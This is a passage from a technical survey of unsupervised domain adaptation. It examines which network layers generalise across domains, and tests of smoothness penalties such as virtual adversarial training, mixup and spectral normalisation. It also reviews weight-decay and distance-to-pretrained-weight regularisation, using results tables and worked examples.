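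Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained image classifiers from scratch and probed every layer. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the seventh layer already gave 95% of the final accuracy. They call the layers after the seventh the tunnel. In the tunnel, the examples of each class contract towards a common centre, and the number of directions in which the features vary noticeably falls to about the number of classes.

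In a test of transfer, new probes were trained on ten classes from a different collection, CIFAR-100. Their accuracy dropped through the tunnel, and the best place for a probe was usually the last layer before it. When a fully connected network was made deeper, the tunnel still started at the fourth layer, so all the additional layers became part of it. These results came from training with no second domain and no domain classifier.

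The tunnel alone could therefore produce the right side of a U-shape. It probably isn't the main cause on MNIST to MNIST-M, because extra layers in the predictor would also have lengthened the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues also tested on new classes, and training on ten other classes doesn't push a network to keep information about them. MNIST-M has the same ten classes as MNIST, so a network can compress its inputs into ten clusters without necessarily losing information the target task requires.

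Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the tunnel is, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each network and each new dataset, they divided the accuracy at the last layer before the output by the accuracy at the best layer. A VGG network with 11 layers retained 89.19% of its best accuracy on average, and one with 17 layers retained 69.41%. But this ratio can fall either because the last layer gets worse or because the best layer improves. Their other measure, which multiplies above-chance accuracy on the training task by above-chance accuracy on the new data, fell only from 0.28 to 0.25.

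The training data mattered more than the architecture. Increasing the number of classes improved the share of accuracy retained the most. Random crops and flips of the training images raised that share from 64.26% to 78.41%. Networks trained on 32-by-32 images from CIFAR always had a tunnel. Of eight widely used networks pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had one, and it was weak. Shu and colleagues and Chuang and colleagues trained from scratch on small images of ten digits, the setting where Harun and colleagues would expect depth to be most harmful.

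The Office-31 experiments do not fit neatly into either group, because Chuang and colleagues varied the number of new layers on top of a pretrained ResNet-50. They trained those layers on a dataset with only 4,652 images across all three domains. The U-shape there shows that adding too many layers can worsen results even when the pretrained network is good.

The probes in those studies learn from labelled examples of the new data. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, also trained probes on the original data alone and tested them on shifted data, which is closer to a source-only model. On CelebA, a set of portraits in which some combinations of attributes are rare, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group was 56.0% with a probe on the last layer before the output and 82.0% with a probe on the best earlier layer. On Waterbirds, where the background usually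 matches the kind of bird, the corresponding figures were 79.4% and 87.1%. The gains were smaller on noisy and blurred versions of CIFAR-10 (2 to 5 points) and on four shifted versions of ImageNet (2 points or less).

Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled examples from the shifted data, but such labels are unavailable in unsupervised domain adaptation. The best layer also changed from one dataset to another. A simpler rule is to use the layer just before the usual one, which requires no target labels. That layer beat the usual one on every dataset in their layer-by-layer comparison, though on Waterbirds its advantage shrank to 0.1 points when the probes could learn from shifted examples.

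They suggest that earlier layers respond less to the shift. For images from rare groups, the distance between test and training features, relative to the spread of the training features, was greatest at the last layer. If earlier layers do respond less, aligning the domains there would start from a smaller gap, although they did not test this.

Two papers from 2026 study this question in large pretrained transformers. In March, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, in *Layer by layer, module by module*. The more the new data differed from ImageNet, the worse the final layers performed relative to the intermediate ones. When they fine-tuned the whole network on the new data before probing, the final layer was best again. So the advantage of intermediate layers depended on the gap between training and test data.

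The second paper, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, November 2026), is much broader and partly corrects that picture. It covers 15 vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, 18 datasets and almost 90,000 probes. The best place to probe was most often in the final layer, but the choice of where to probe within a layer mattered more than the choice of layer. Activations inside the feedforward network, a small two-layer network within each transformer layer, were the best choice in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The layer's output, which is the usual choice, was best in 5.9%.

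Depth did matter when the shift was severe. In the test closest to domain adaptation, the classifier was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and evaluated on corrupted ones. As the corruption grew stronger, the best layer moved earlier in the network and the gain from choosing it increased.

The gains were modest for the strongest models. Among versions with 307 million parameters, the best location beat the standard one by an average of 4.4 points for an older supervised transformer, 2.4 for DINOv2, 1.7 for DINOv3 and 1.8 for AIMv2. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and AIMv2 learned to predict images piece by piece. These gains are upper limits. Odonnat and colleagues chose the location with the highest test accuracy out of more than a hundred, so some of the gain is luck.

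None of the work on frozen networks trains a domain classifier, so it doesn't measure how much damage alignment would do at each layer of a modern network. It does suggest that the loss of nearly 20 points on small digit networks is a poor predictor of the loss in a large pretrained encoder. In large pretrained encoders, the choice of layer seems to make a difference of a few points on most data, and more when the target domain is far from anything in the pretraining set.

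## Experiments that add Lipschitz penalties

In 2019 Chuang and colleagues recommended regularising the encoder's Lipschitz constant, but they did not test this. Most experiments that look like tests of it penalise a different function. Some penalise the sensitivity of the whole model's predictions, and others penalise only the layers after the encoder, usually at target inputs alone. These experiments can show that penalising the whole model helps, or that smoothness near target data helps, but neither result implies that penalising the encoder helps, because an encoder can stretch its features by any factor if the predictor shrinks them by the same factor.

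### Virtual adversarial training

The most influential of these penalties in domain adaptation is virtual adversarial training (VAT), one of the two penalties in the VADA model of Shu and colleagues. For each input $x$, the program looks for the change $r$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that most alters the predicted class probabilities $h(x)$. It then penalises that alteration:

$$L_v = \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,h(x+r)\big)\Big].$$

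KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when the two are the same. The formula compares the model's prediction with its prediction at a nearby input and doesn't use true labels, so it can be applied to target images.

The divergence is at its minimum at $r = 0$, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction for $r$. For small $r$ the divergence is about $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the worst direction is the one that $H$ stretches most. Power iteration finds this direction, as in spectral normalisation. It takes a tiny random step, computes the gradient there, which is roughly $H$ times the step, and rescales that gradient to length $\epsilon$. Implementations usually run a single round.

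Suppose a two-class model computes a score with slope 2 everywhere and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, and let $\epsilon = 1$. The worst change to an image moves its score by 2 towards the other class. An image with probability 0.5 drops to 0.12, and its penalty is 0.43. An image with probability 0.999 drops only to 0.993, and its penalty is 0.004. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by flattening the score or by moving the decision boundary away from the images.

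The penalty acts only near the data, because the search for $r$ stays within $\epsilon$ of a training image. Farther away, the model can switch classes arbitrarily steeply, whereas a cap on spectral norms limits the slope everywhere. The penalty also acts on the whole classifier, so moving a scale factor from the encoder to the predictor doesn't change the penalty.

Shu and colleagues needed VAT to support VADA's other penalty, the entropy of the predictions on target images, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. Minimising entropy pushes decision boundaries away from target images. This relies on the cluster assumption, that inputs form clusters and each cluster has a single class. But a flexible network can be confident on every training image and still switch class on inputs very close to it, which makes low entropy on the training images a poor guide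 to its predictions on new ones. VAT penalises such switches.

Smoothness near target data rules out alignments that break up clusters, but it does not rule out a complete swap of the classes. In the earlier example with ten target images, five of each class, 252 alignments were equally good under the training objective. If the images form two clusters, one per class, and no boundary may cut through a cluster, only the correct alignment and the complete swap remain, and their average error is still one half. Something else has to favour the correct alignment. Usually that is the source training, which already classifies more target images correctly than incorrectly in most clusters.

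### The ablation by Shu and colleagues

Shu and colleagues trained VADA with and without VAT on seven tasks to measure what VAT adds. Two tasks go from computer-generated images to photographs, one with digits and one with traffic signs. Two more go between CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain everyday photographs and share nine classes. All figures are target accuracies in percent, on images with normalised colour channels.

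| Source to target | DANN | DANN + entropy | DANN + entropy + VAT | Gain from VAT | Images that VAT covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 94.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | +1.9 | target |
| SVHN to MNIST | 68.3 | 83.1 | 94.5 | +11.4 | target |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.6 | 66.8 | 73.3 | +6.5 | both |
| synthetic digits to SVHN | 90.1 | 93.4 | 94.9 | +1.5 | both |
| synthetic to real traffic signs | 97.5 | 98.4 | 99.2 | +0.8 | both |
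| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.3 | −0.8 | both |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 71.4 | +2.8 | target |

The mean gain is 3.4 points, and nearly half of the total gain comes from SVHN to MNIST. DANN had the most accuracy to recover on that task, where it scored 68.3%, well below the 82.4% of a source-only model. The entropy term alone raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, more than VAT did. Each setting has only one figure, so the four differences smaller than 2 points could be due to chance.

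For each task, the penalty weights and the length of training were tuned on 1,000 labelled target images. At 70% accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to tell a good setting from a bad one. The search covered only two values for each weight, so the tuning probably explains only part of the gains. But the table shows how well VAT works when it is tuned with target labels, which a practitioner of unsupervised adaptation doesn't have.

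On three tasks, including the one with the largest gain, VAT was applied only to target images. In the settings listed for the two tasks between CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the weight of the domain classifier is also zero, so nothing in training pushed the encoder to align the domains. The 2.8-point gain from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence that smoothness near target data helps, and is unrelated to the choice of encoder class.

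The second stage of training, DIRT-T, isolates the same effect better. It starts from a trained VADA model, drops the source labels and the domain classifier, and minimises entropy and VAT on target images, with an extra term that keeps each new model's predictions close to its predecessor's. Shu and colleagues ran this stage with and without VAT, starting from the same models, which had been trained without it. VAT raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.5 points on all six tasks they tried. They left out CIFAR-10 to STL-10 because STL-10 has too few training images to estimate the entropy. On SVHN to MNIST, final accuracy was 99.4% whether or not the first stage had used VAT, so the 11.4-point gain in the table did not last. But on MNIST to SVHN, models that used VAT from the beginning reached 76.5%, compared with 69.8% for those that used it only in the second stage.

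### Smoothness between target images

VAT leaves the space between training images alone. Mao, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extended the penalty to that space. Their program takes two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ from the same domain, draws a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and blends both the images and the model's predictions:

$$\tilde x = t\,x_i + (1-t)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = t\,h(x_i) + (1-t)\,h(x_j).$$

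The penalty is the divergence between $\tilde y$ and the prediction $h(\tilde x)$. It is zero when predictions change linearly from one image to the other, which is the least steep way to go from one value to another. Like VAT, it applies to the whole classifier, but it is faster, taking about 100 seconds per thousand training steps compared with 140 for VAT.

| Source to target | Entropy + VAT | Entropy + mixup | Entropy + VAT + mixup |
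|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 95.7 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 94.5 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 73.3 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| synthetic digits to SVHN | 94.9 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 78.3 | 79.5 |

Mixup beat VAT on all six tasks, by 4.4 points on average, and adding VAT to mixup helped on five of them. But the comparison favours mixup, because Mao and colleagues copied the VAT results from the 2018 paper and tuned their own model, again on 1,000 labelled target images, over seven values of the target weight instead of two. On MNIST to SVHN they used a weight six times as large and report that VADA collapses at that value. Mixup may therefore help partly by allowing a heavier entropy penalty without collapse.

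They also ran the hardest task ten times, which few papers in this literature do. On MNIST to SVHN with normalised images, accuracy averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the second training stage raised it to 95.1%. A network trained on SVHN's own labels reached 96.5%. Without the normalisation, final accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 95.9%, so reporting one run per setting can be misleading by ten points or more.

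The version of the method that worked better tolerates steeper predictions, which counts against attributing these gains to a tight Lipschitz limit. Blending the probabilities, as in the formula above, was unstable, and two of ten runs without normalisation ended below 20% accuracy. Mao and colleagues therefore blended the scores that the model computes before it turns them into probabilities. For two images with scores of −5 and 5, taking the distance between them as 1, blending probabilities requires a slope of about 1, while blending scores allows a slope of up to 2.5 in the middle.

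### Noise on the target features

Cai, Wang and He (2019), in *Learning Smooth Representation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, dropped the domain classifier altogether. Their training repeats three steps:

1. It trains the encoder and predictor on labelled source images.
2. It computes the features of target images and adds a small change to them, either random noise or the change that most alters the prediction.
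3. It updates the encoder alone, with the predictor frozen, so that the prediction on the changed features matches the prediction on the original ones.

The third step updates only the encoder, but it reduces the predictor's sensitivity at the places where the encoder puts target images, so it doesn't test a penalty on the encoder's own Lipschitz constant. The encoder can most easily reduce this sensitivity by moving features away from the decision boundary, which can mean stretching them. For example, if the predictor's score equals a single feature, with a boundary at 0, noise of size 0.5 can move a target feature from 1 to 0.5 and lower its probability from 0.73 to 0.62. If the encoder stretches everything tenfold, the feature sits at 10 and the same noise barely changes the probability. The penalty nearly vanishes, while the encoder's Lipschitz constant grows by a factor of ten.

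The loss also encourages both smoothness and confidence, because it compares the predictions by cross-entropy, which is their divergence plus the entropy of one of them. Even without noise, it would push the model towards confident predictions on target images, as VADA's entropy term does. Cai and colleagues report no result without noise, so their gains over a source-only model cannot be credited to smoothness alone.

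With random noise, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 98.9% on SVHN to MNIST and from 63.4% to 95.0% on USPS to MNIST. On VisDA, which goes from rendered 3D models to photographs in 12 classes, it rose from 52.4% to 73.5%, compared with 57.4% for DANN. On the small Office-31 collection, the method averaged 73.5%, slightly below DANN's 74.3%, and the paper attributes this to the shortage of target images.

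Adding the noise to the images instead of the features mostly failed. On VisDA, accuracy fell to 58.0% with random noise and to about 10%, close to chance, with the two kinds of adversarial noise. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the high dimension of images, but that can't be the full explanation, since VAT in VADA also perturbs images and works.

Their argument from dimension rests on a theorem by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner about nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a target example the label of the closest source example. For inputs in a unit cube with $d$ dimensions and $m$ labelled source examples, the expected target error is at most

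$$2R^* + \Phi(\lambda) + \frac{4\lambda\sqrt d}{\rho\, m^{1/(d+1)}} .$$

$R^*$ is the lowest target error that any classifier can reach. The number $\rho$, at most 1, is the smallest ratio of source to target probability over small boxes. $\Phi(\lambda)$ bounds the share of target inputs that are closer than $1/\lambda$ to an input with the opposite label. Because $\Phi(\lambda)$ describes the true labels, no training method can lower it. Cai and colleagues instead apply it to the network's predictions.

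The bound is also vacuous at the sizes used in the experiments, so the support for the method is only experimental. No two points in the cube are further apart than $\sqrt d$, so $\Phi(\lambda)$ equals 1 unless $\lambda$ is at least $1/\sqrt d$. At that value the last term is at least $4/m^{1/(d+1)}$, and bringing it below 1 takes more than $4^{d+1}$ labelled examples, which is over $10^{77}$ for 128 features. If the domains do not overlap, $\rho$ is 0 and no number of examples is enough.

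The follow-up, *Unsupervised Adaptive Semantic Segmentation with Local Lipschitz Constraint* (Cai and He, 2021), has a better ablation. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Here the source is street scenes from a video game (GTA5) or a virtual city (SYNTHIA), and the target is photographs of streets in real cities (Cityscapes). The penalty measures how much the per-pixel predictions change when Gaussian noise is added to the features of target images after the last convolutional layer. It smooths the layers after the encoder, near target features. The scores below are the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

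| Training | GTA5 to Cityscapes | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| source-only | 37.3 | 40.4 |
| adversarial alignment | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| noise penalty | 44.0 | 47.4 |
| alignment and penalty | 45.2 | 49.2 |
| alignment, penalty and self-training | 49.1 | 54.0 |

The penalty alone did as well as alignment alone. The alignment figures match those published for an earlier method, so the margins of 1.6 and 0.7 points may come from differences in code. With a simpler network on GTA5, the penalty raised the score from 36.5 to 43.2, and adding alignment raised it by only another 0.3. This is good evidence that smoothness near target data helps even without domain alignment.

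Self-training, in the last row, treats the model's own predictions on target images as labels. Cai and He used the penalty to weight these labels, so a pixel counts less if noise easily changes its prediction. This weighting beat a fixed confidence threshold by 1 point on both tasks.

### Graph data

You et al.'s spectral regularisation penalises the encoder's sensitivity to edges or node attributes. It is one of the few real encoder penalties in this literature. In 2024, Liu et al. reran it on networks of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to predict a paper's topic. They compared it with six other adaptation methods and with neural networks trained only on source data.

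Across six transfers between three citation networks, spectral regularisation reached an average macro-F1 (an accuracy-like score that weights every class equally) of 75.0, second among the seven adaptation methods. The best source-only network, a plain graph convolutional network, reached 68.5. The comparison does not include the method without its penalty, so it does not show how much of the 6.4-point gain came from the penalty.

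On two social networks of video-game streamers the order reversed, with the plain network scoring 54.6 and 51.0 and spectral regularisation 50.3 and 46.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of several adaptation methods on these datasets to the links, which often join users with different labels.

Liu and colleagues' own method changes the encoder's architecture, which lowers its Lipschitz constant according to their theory. A graph network alternates trainable layers with propagation, which replaces each node's features with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours. Their method uses one trainable layer, with no propagation on the source graph and several rounds on the target graph. On one transfer, macro-F1 was 57.4 without propagation, 55.7 with propagation on the source only, 72.4 with propagation on both and 75.4 with propagation on the target only. The full method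 averaged 77.9 across the six transfers.

These scores do not confirm the theory's explanation, because the tables report F1 and not Lipschitz constants. A simpler explanation is that papers that cite each other tend to share a topic, so averaging over neighbours makes predictions smooth across the target graph in a way that matches the labels. If so, the result belongs with VAT and mixup as evidence that smoothness near target data helps. This explanation also fits the decline in scores on one transfer after about 15 rounds of propagation, when each node's features are an average over a very wide neighbourhood.

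### Spectral normalisation of the encoder under changed dynamics

The most direct recent test of limiting only the encoder comes from robot control. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to walk while physical properties such as mass and joint damping varied. An encoder turns the robot's recent movements into a short feature vector, which the control policy uses to adjust to the current physics. The policy gets no data from the changed conditions in advance, so the setting is harder than unsupervised domain adaptation.

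Their theorem bounds the drop in reward under changed physics by a quantity that grows with a Lipschitz constant of the encoder. To lower that constant, they train the encoder with a contrastive loss that treats movements produced by the same physics as related. As an alternative, they replaced this loss with spectral normalisation of the encoder's layers. The closest baseline with neither is their variational autoencoder, which learns features by predicting the robot's next state. The table gives average rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

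| Robot and condition | Neither | Spectral normalisation | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, familiar physics | 2462 | 4384 | 4884 |
| Walker2d, damping × 0.3 | 4733 | 4646 | 5342 |
| Walker2d, damping × 2.2 | 4708 | 4677 | 5349 |
| Walker2d, physics changing over time | 4673 | 4661 | 5293 |
| Walker2d, one joint disabled | 238 | 335 | 952 |
| Ant, familiar physics | 2888 | 5538 | 5184 |
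| Ant, damping × 0.3 | 3629 | 3329 | 4797 |
| Ant, damping × 2.2 | 3602 | 2612 | 4789 |
| Ant, physics changing over time | 3087 | 2969 | 3462 |
| Ant, one joint disabled | 729 | 248 | 1003 |

In familiar conditions, spectral normalisation nearly doubled the reward on both robots, and on Ant it beat the contrastive loss. Under changed conditions, it barely raised the reward on Walker2d and lowered it on Ant, by 27% when damping was 2.2 times as high. Xu and colleagues conclude that a smooth encoder also needs features whose layout reflects the physics. The contrastive loss produces this layout by using information about which movements came from the same physical settings, which spectral normalisation lacks.

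However, the experiment tests a different constant from the one in the theorem. The theorem divides the distance between average features by the total variation between two distributions of movements, which never exceeds 1. Xu and colleagues state that spectral normalisation caps this ratio at 1, but it only limits how much the encoder stretches ordinary distances. If two kinds of movement never overlap and lie 10 apart, their total variation is 1, and an encoder that leaves distances unchanged has a ratio of 10. So the failure under shift does not contradict the theorem. It is evidence against the simpler advice to cap the spectral norm of every encoder layer at 1, though Xu and colleagues tried no looser cap.

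Smoothness also seems to have hurt the contrastive version on the HalfCheetah robot. In familiar conditions, the contrastive version scored 5799, while a method that regresses the physical parameters scored 6636. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smoothness constraint dampens the fast, forceful reactions this robot needs.

### Which directions a penalty must cover

Spectral normalisation limits every direction of the input equally. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, asks which directions a sensitivity penalty has to cover in order to help after deployment. Suppose that deployment changes an input by $\Delta$ without changing its label, and that $\Delta$ does not depend on the input. Let $\Sigma_{\text{task}} = \mathbb E[\Delta\Delta^\top]$, a matrix that records in which directions inputs move and how far. The training penalty is

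$$\lambda\, \mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Tr}\big(J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Sigma'\big)\big],$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of the encoder at $x$, and $\Sigma'$ is the designer's choice of directions to penalise. This is a penalty on the encoder itself.

The theorem covers a linear model with weights $v$ when trained without a penalty and $w = (I + 2\lambda\Sigma')^{-1}v$ when trained with one. The drift, defined as the average squared change in the output at deployment, is $w^\top\Sigma_{\text{task}}w$. As $\lambda$ grows, the drift goes to zero for every $v$ in the range of $\Sigma_{\text{task}}$ if and only if the range of $\Sigma'$ contains that of $\Sigma_{\text{task}}$, because the penalty does not shrink weights along directions in the null space of $\Sigma'$, however large $\lambda$ is.

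As a small example, suppose the first input coordinate contains the class information and only the second shifts in deployment, with variance 1. Let $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\lambda = 1$.

| Penalised directions | Weights after training | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.36 |
| both equally | (0.27, 0.20) | 0.04 |
| only the second, which moves | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.04 |
| only the first | (0.27, 0.60) | 0.36 |

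Rajput recommends penalising all directions equally when nobody knows which ones will move, because that always lowers the drift. In the table, however, the equal penalty divides both weights by 3, so a classifier with its threshold at 0 gives every input the same label as before. Rajput notes that rescaling an encoder changes the penalty without changing the model, and fixes a scale elsewhere in the theory, but in the linear formula the equal penalty lowers the drift only by shrinking the output. Only the penalty on the direction that moves improves the ratio of useful to harmful weight, from 4:3 to 4:1.

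The experiments support the ordering when the experimenter knows the directions. Rajput added strong noise along 16 known directions at test time on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Removing those directions from the model gave 75.8% accuracy, spreading the removal evenly gave 65.5%, removing the wrong directions gave 44.1%, and doing nothing gave 39.9%. Removing directions this way is not a trainable penalty, and the paper lists as a known failure that an ordinary penalty at practical strength may not separate the right directions from the wrong ones.

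The Fashion-MNIST result is one of 15 comparisons across seven application areas, and the regularised model beat the unregularised one in all 15. On DomainNet, a domain adaptation benchmark with images in several styles, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 42.2%. The type of penalty differs between comparisons, so together the results don't support any one type.

The main obstacle for unsupervised domain adaptation is that $\Sigma_{\text{task}}$ is unknown, and Rajput leaves estimating it from unlabelled data as an open problem. MNIST-M also breaks the assumption that the change is independent of the input, because the photograph raises pixel values outside the digit and lowers them inside it.

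One experiment in the paper compares a penalty on the encoder with VAT, which penalises the whole model. Accuracy under the worst of several shifts was 62.5% with no penalty, 69.2% with the encoder penalty and 81.7% with VAT. The theorem does not predict VAT's advantage, because VAT covers few directions at each input. But VAT chooses those directions by their effect on the prediction, which an encoder penalty cannot take into account.

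## Experiments that limit weight norms

No published study seems to vary the norm of the encoder's weights in unsupervised domain adaptation and report the target error. Researchers do vary weight decay, which penalizes large weights, but they draw it at random along with many other settings. *DART* (2024) studies adaptation that must also withstand deliberately altered images. Its decay coefficient ranges from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$, but the learning rate, dropout and other settings change too, so the effect of the decay can't be isolated. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) uses a similar random search for methods, including DANN, that must work on a domain they have no data from. Both studies set the network's weight decay to 0 on the digit tasks.

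The evidence comes from related settings. Some of these experiments use labelled target images, some use no target images, and almost none train an encoder to align two domains.

### Weight decay, distance penalties and projections

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights $w$ to the training loss $J$:

$$J(w) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad w \leftarrow (1-\eta\alpha)\,w - \eta\nabla J(w).$$

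The second formula is one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$. It shrinks every weight by the same fraction and then applies the gradient of the loss.

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the reference point 0 with the pretrained weights $w^0$:

$$J(w) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|w - w^0\|^2 .$$

This penalty is called $L^2$-SP, where SP stands for starting point. A newly added output layer has no pretrained weights, so it gets ordinary weight decay.

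The two penalties differ most where the training data say little. Treat $J$ as quadratic and take a direction in which its curvature is $h$ and its minimum is at $w^*$. With the distance penalty, training ends at

$$\frac{h\,w^* + \alpha\,w^0}{h+\alpha},$$

and with weight decay at the same expression with $w^0 = 0$. Suppose that a pretrained weight is 2, the training data favour 3, and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the data determine the weight firmly ($h = 10$), both penalties leave it close to 3, at 2.99 and 2.97. If they barely determine it ($h = 0.001$), the distance penalty leaves it at 2.01 and weight decay reduces it to 0.03. Weight decay therefore removes whatever the pretrained network knew that the new training data don't confirm. Under a domain shift some of that knowledge may be what the target data require.

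A projection sets a hard limit instead. After each ordinary training step, the program checks how far a layer has moved from its starting weights $W^0$. If the distance exceeds a radius $\gamma$, it moves the new weights $\widehat W$ back to that radius:

$$W \leftarrow W^0 + \min\Big(1, \frac{\gamma}{\|\widehat W - W^0\|}\Big)\big(\widehat W - W^0\big).$$

*Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) keeps each layer's weights within a distance $\gamma$ of their starting values $W^0$. With $W^0 = 0$, this caps the norm of the layer. The paper tests two distances, the Frobenius norm and the maximum absolute row sum of the change in weights. Suppose that $W^0$ has rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, a training step produces rows $(3,1)$ and $(4,7)$, and $\gamma = 1$. The Frobenius distance is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, so the projection divides both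 changes by 2.24 and gives $(3, 0.45)$ and $(4, 5.89)$. The row-sum version treats each row separately. The first row has moved by 1, so it stays as it is, and the second has moved by 2, so it goes back to $(4,6)$.

### Weight decay in networks with normalisation layers

Many image networks place a batch normalisation layer after each convolution. For each feature, this layer subtracts the mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. Dividing the convolution's weights by 1,000 also divides the mean and standard deviation by 1,000, so the normalised output stays the same. Weight decay can therefore make these weights very small without making the encoder any smoother or less flexible. Van Laarhoven concluded in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) that weight decay has no regularising effect in such networks and instead changes the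 effective learning rate.

This follows from $J(cw) = J(w)$ for every $c > 0$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ shows that the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to $w$ shows that $\nabla J(cw) = \nabla J(w)/c$, so halving the weights doubles the gradient. The function depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and a step turns the vector by an angle of about $\eta\|\nabla J\|/\|w\|$. Halving the weights therefore quadruples the angle, and the effective learning rate is $\eta/\|w\|^2$.

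Steps perpendicular to the weights increase their norm, so without weight decay the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate falls. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate of a residual network trained on CIFAR-100 without decay fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs. With decay it stayed roughly constant within each stage of training, and the paper attributes nearly all of the benefit of decay to this effect.

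*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that the growth and shrinkage of the weights come into balance with decay and a constant learning rate. In plain gradient descent, each step adds $\eta^2\|\nabla J\|^2$ to the squared length of the weights and removes about $2\eta\alpha\|w\|^2$. When the two are equal, the weights turn by $\sqrt{2\eta\alpha}$ radians per step, which is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.0005$. Doubling the decay makes the weights turn 41% faster but doesn't change the set of functions that the layer can compute.

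This argument does not apply to every parameter. The output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so decay there does limit the scores. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that decay on the trainable scales and shifts of normalisation layers can also regularise a network. This requires a path from them to the output without another normalisation layer, as in residual networks. On SVHN, where baseline accuracy was already 98.79%, decaying the scales and shifts made no difference.

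The sum of all the layers' weight norms is a poor measure of complexity. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two normalised layers far more than the output layer under identical settings, and most of the shrinkage in the normalised layers would not change the function. The convolutions that Chuang and colleagues added to their digit encoders also had batch normalisation, so a sweep of weight decay on those encoders would mostly have varied the effective step size.

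Limiting the distance from the starting weights does restrict a normalised layer. If the weights stay within $\gamma$ of $w^0$, and $\gamma$ is smaller than $\|w^0\|$, their direction can turn by at most $\arcsin(\gamma/\|w^0\|)$. When $\gamma$ is a tenth of $\|w^0\|$, the direction can turn by at most 5.7 degrees.

### Distance penalties in domain adaptation

*Model Adaptation* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test within unsupervised adaptation. It went online in 2025 but includes comparisons only with methods from 2019 and earlier. The learner has unlabelled target images and a classifier trained on the source domain, but no source data. A generator is trained to produce images that resemble the target domain and that the classifier assigns to a requested class. The classifier then trains on these images, with a penalty $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_S\|^2$ on the squared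 distance between its weights $\theta$ and the source-trained weights $\theta_S$. The table gives target accuracy in percent for a small network.

| Transfer | Source-only | Generated images | With distance penalty | With entropy and smoothness penalties too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 68.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| MNIST to USPS | 85.3 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| USPS to MNIST | 71.0 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
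| MNIST to MNIST-M | 50.3 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |

The distance penalty added 1.0 points on average, and 2.4 on MNIST to MNIST-M. The standard deviations for that transfer were 0.5 and 0.3, so the gain is probably real. The other transfers left little room for improvement. Li, Jiao and colleagues report results for only one strength of the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show a trade-off. They also apply the penalty to the whole classifier, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the encoder, and they don't train the encoder to match source and target features.

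Rozantsev, Salzmann and Fua (2016), in *Beyond Sharing Weights for Deep Domain Adaptation*, used two encoders, one for each domain, and trained them to produce similar feature distributions. In selected layers they let the weights differ, with a penalty based on the distance

$$\|a\,\theta_S + b - \theta_T\|^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers learned for each layer. The factor $a$ lets one encoder's weights be a rescaled copy of the other's at no cost, which suits networks where scale doesn't matter.

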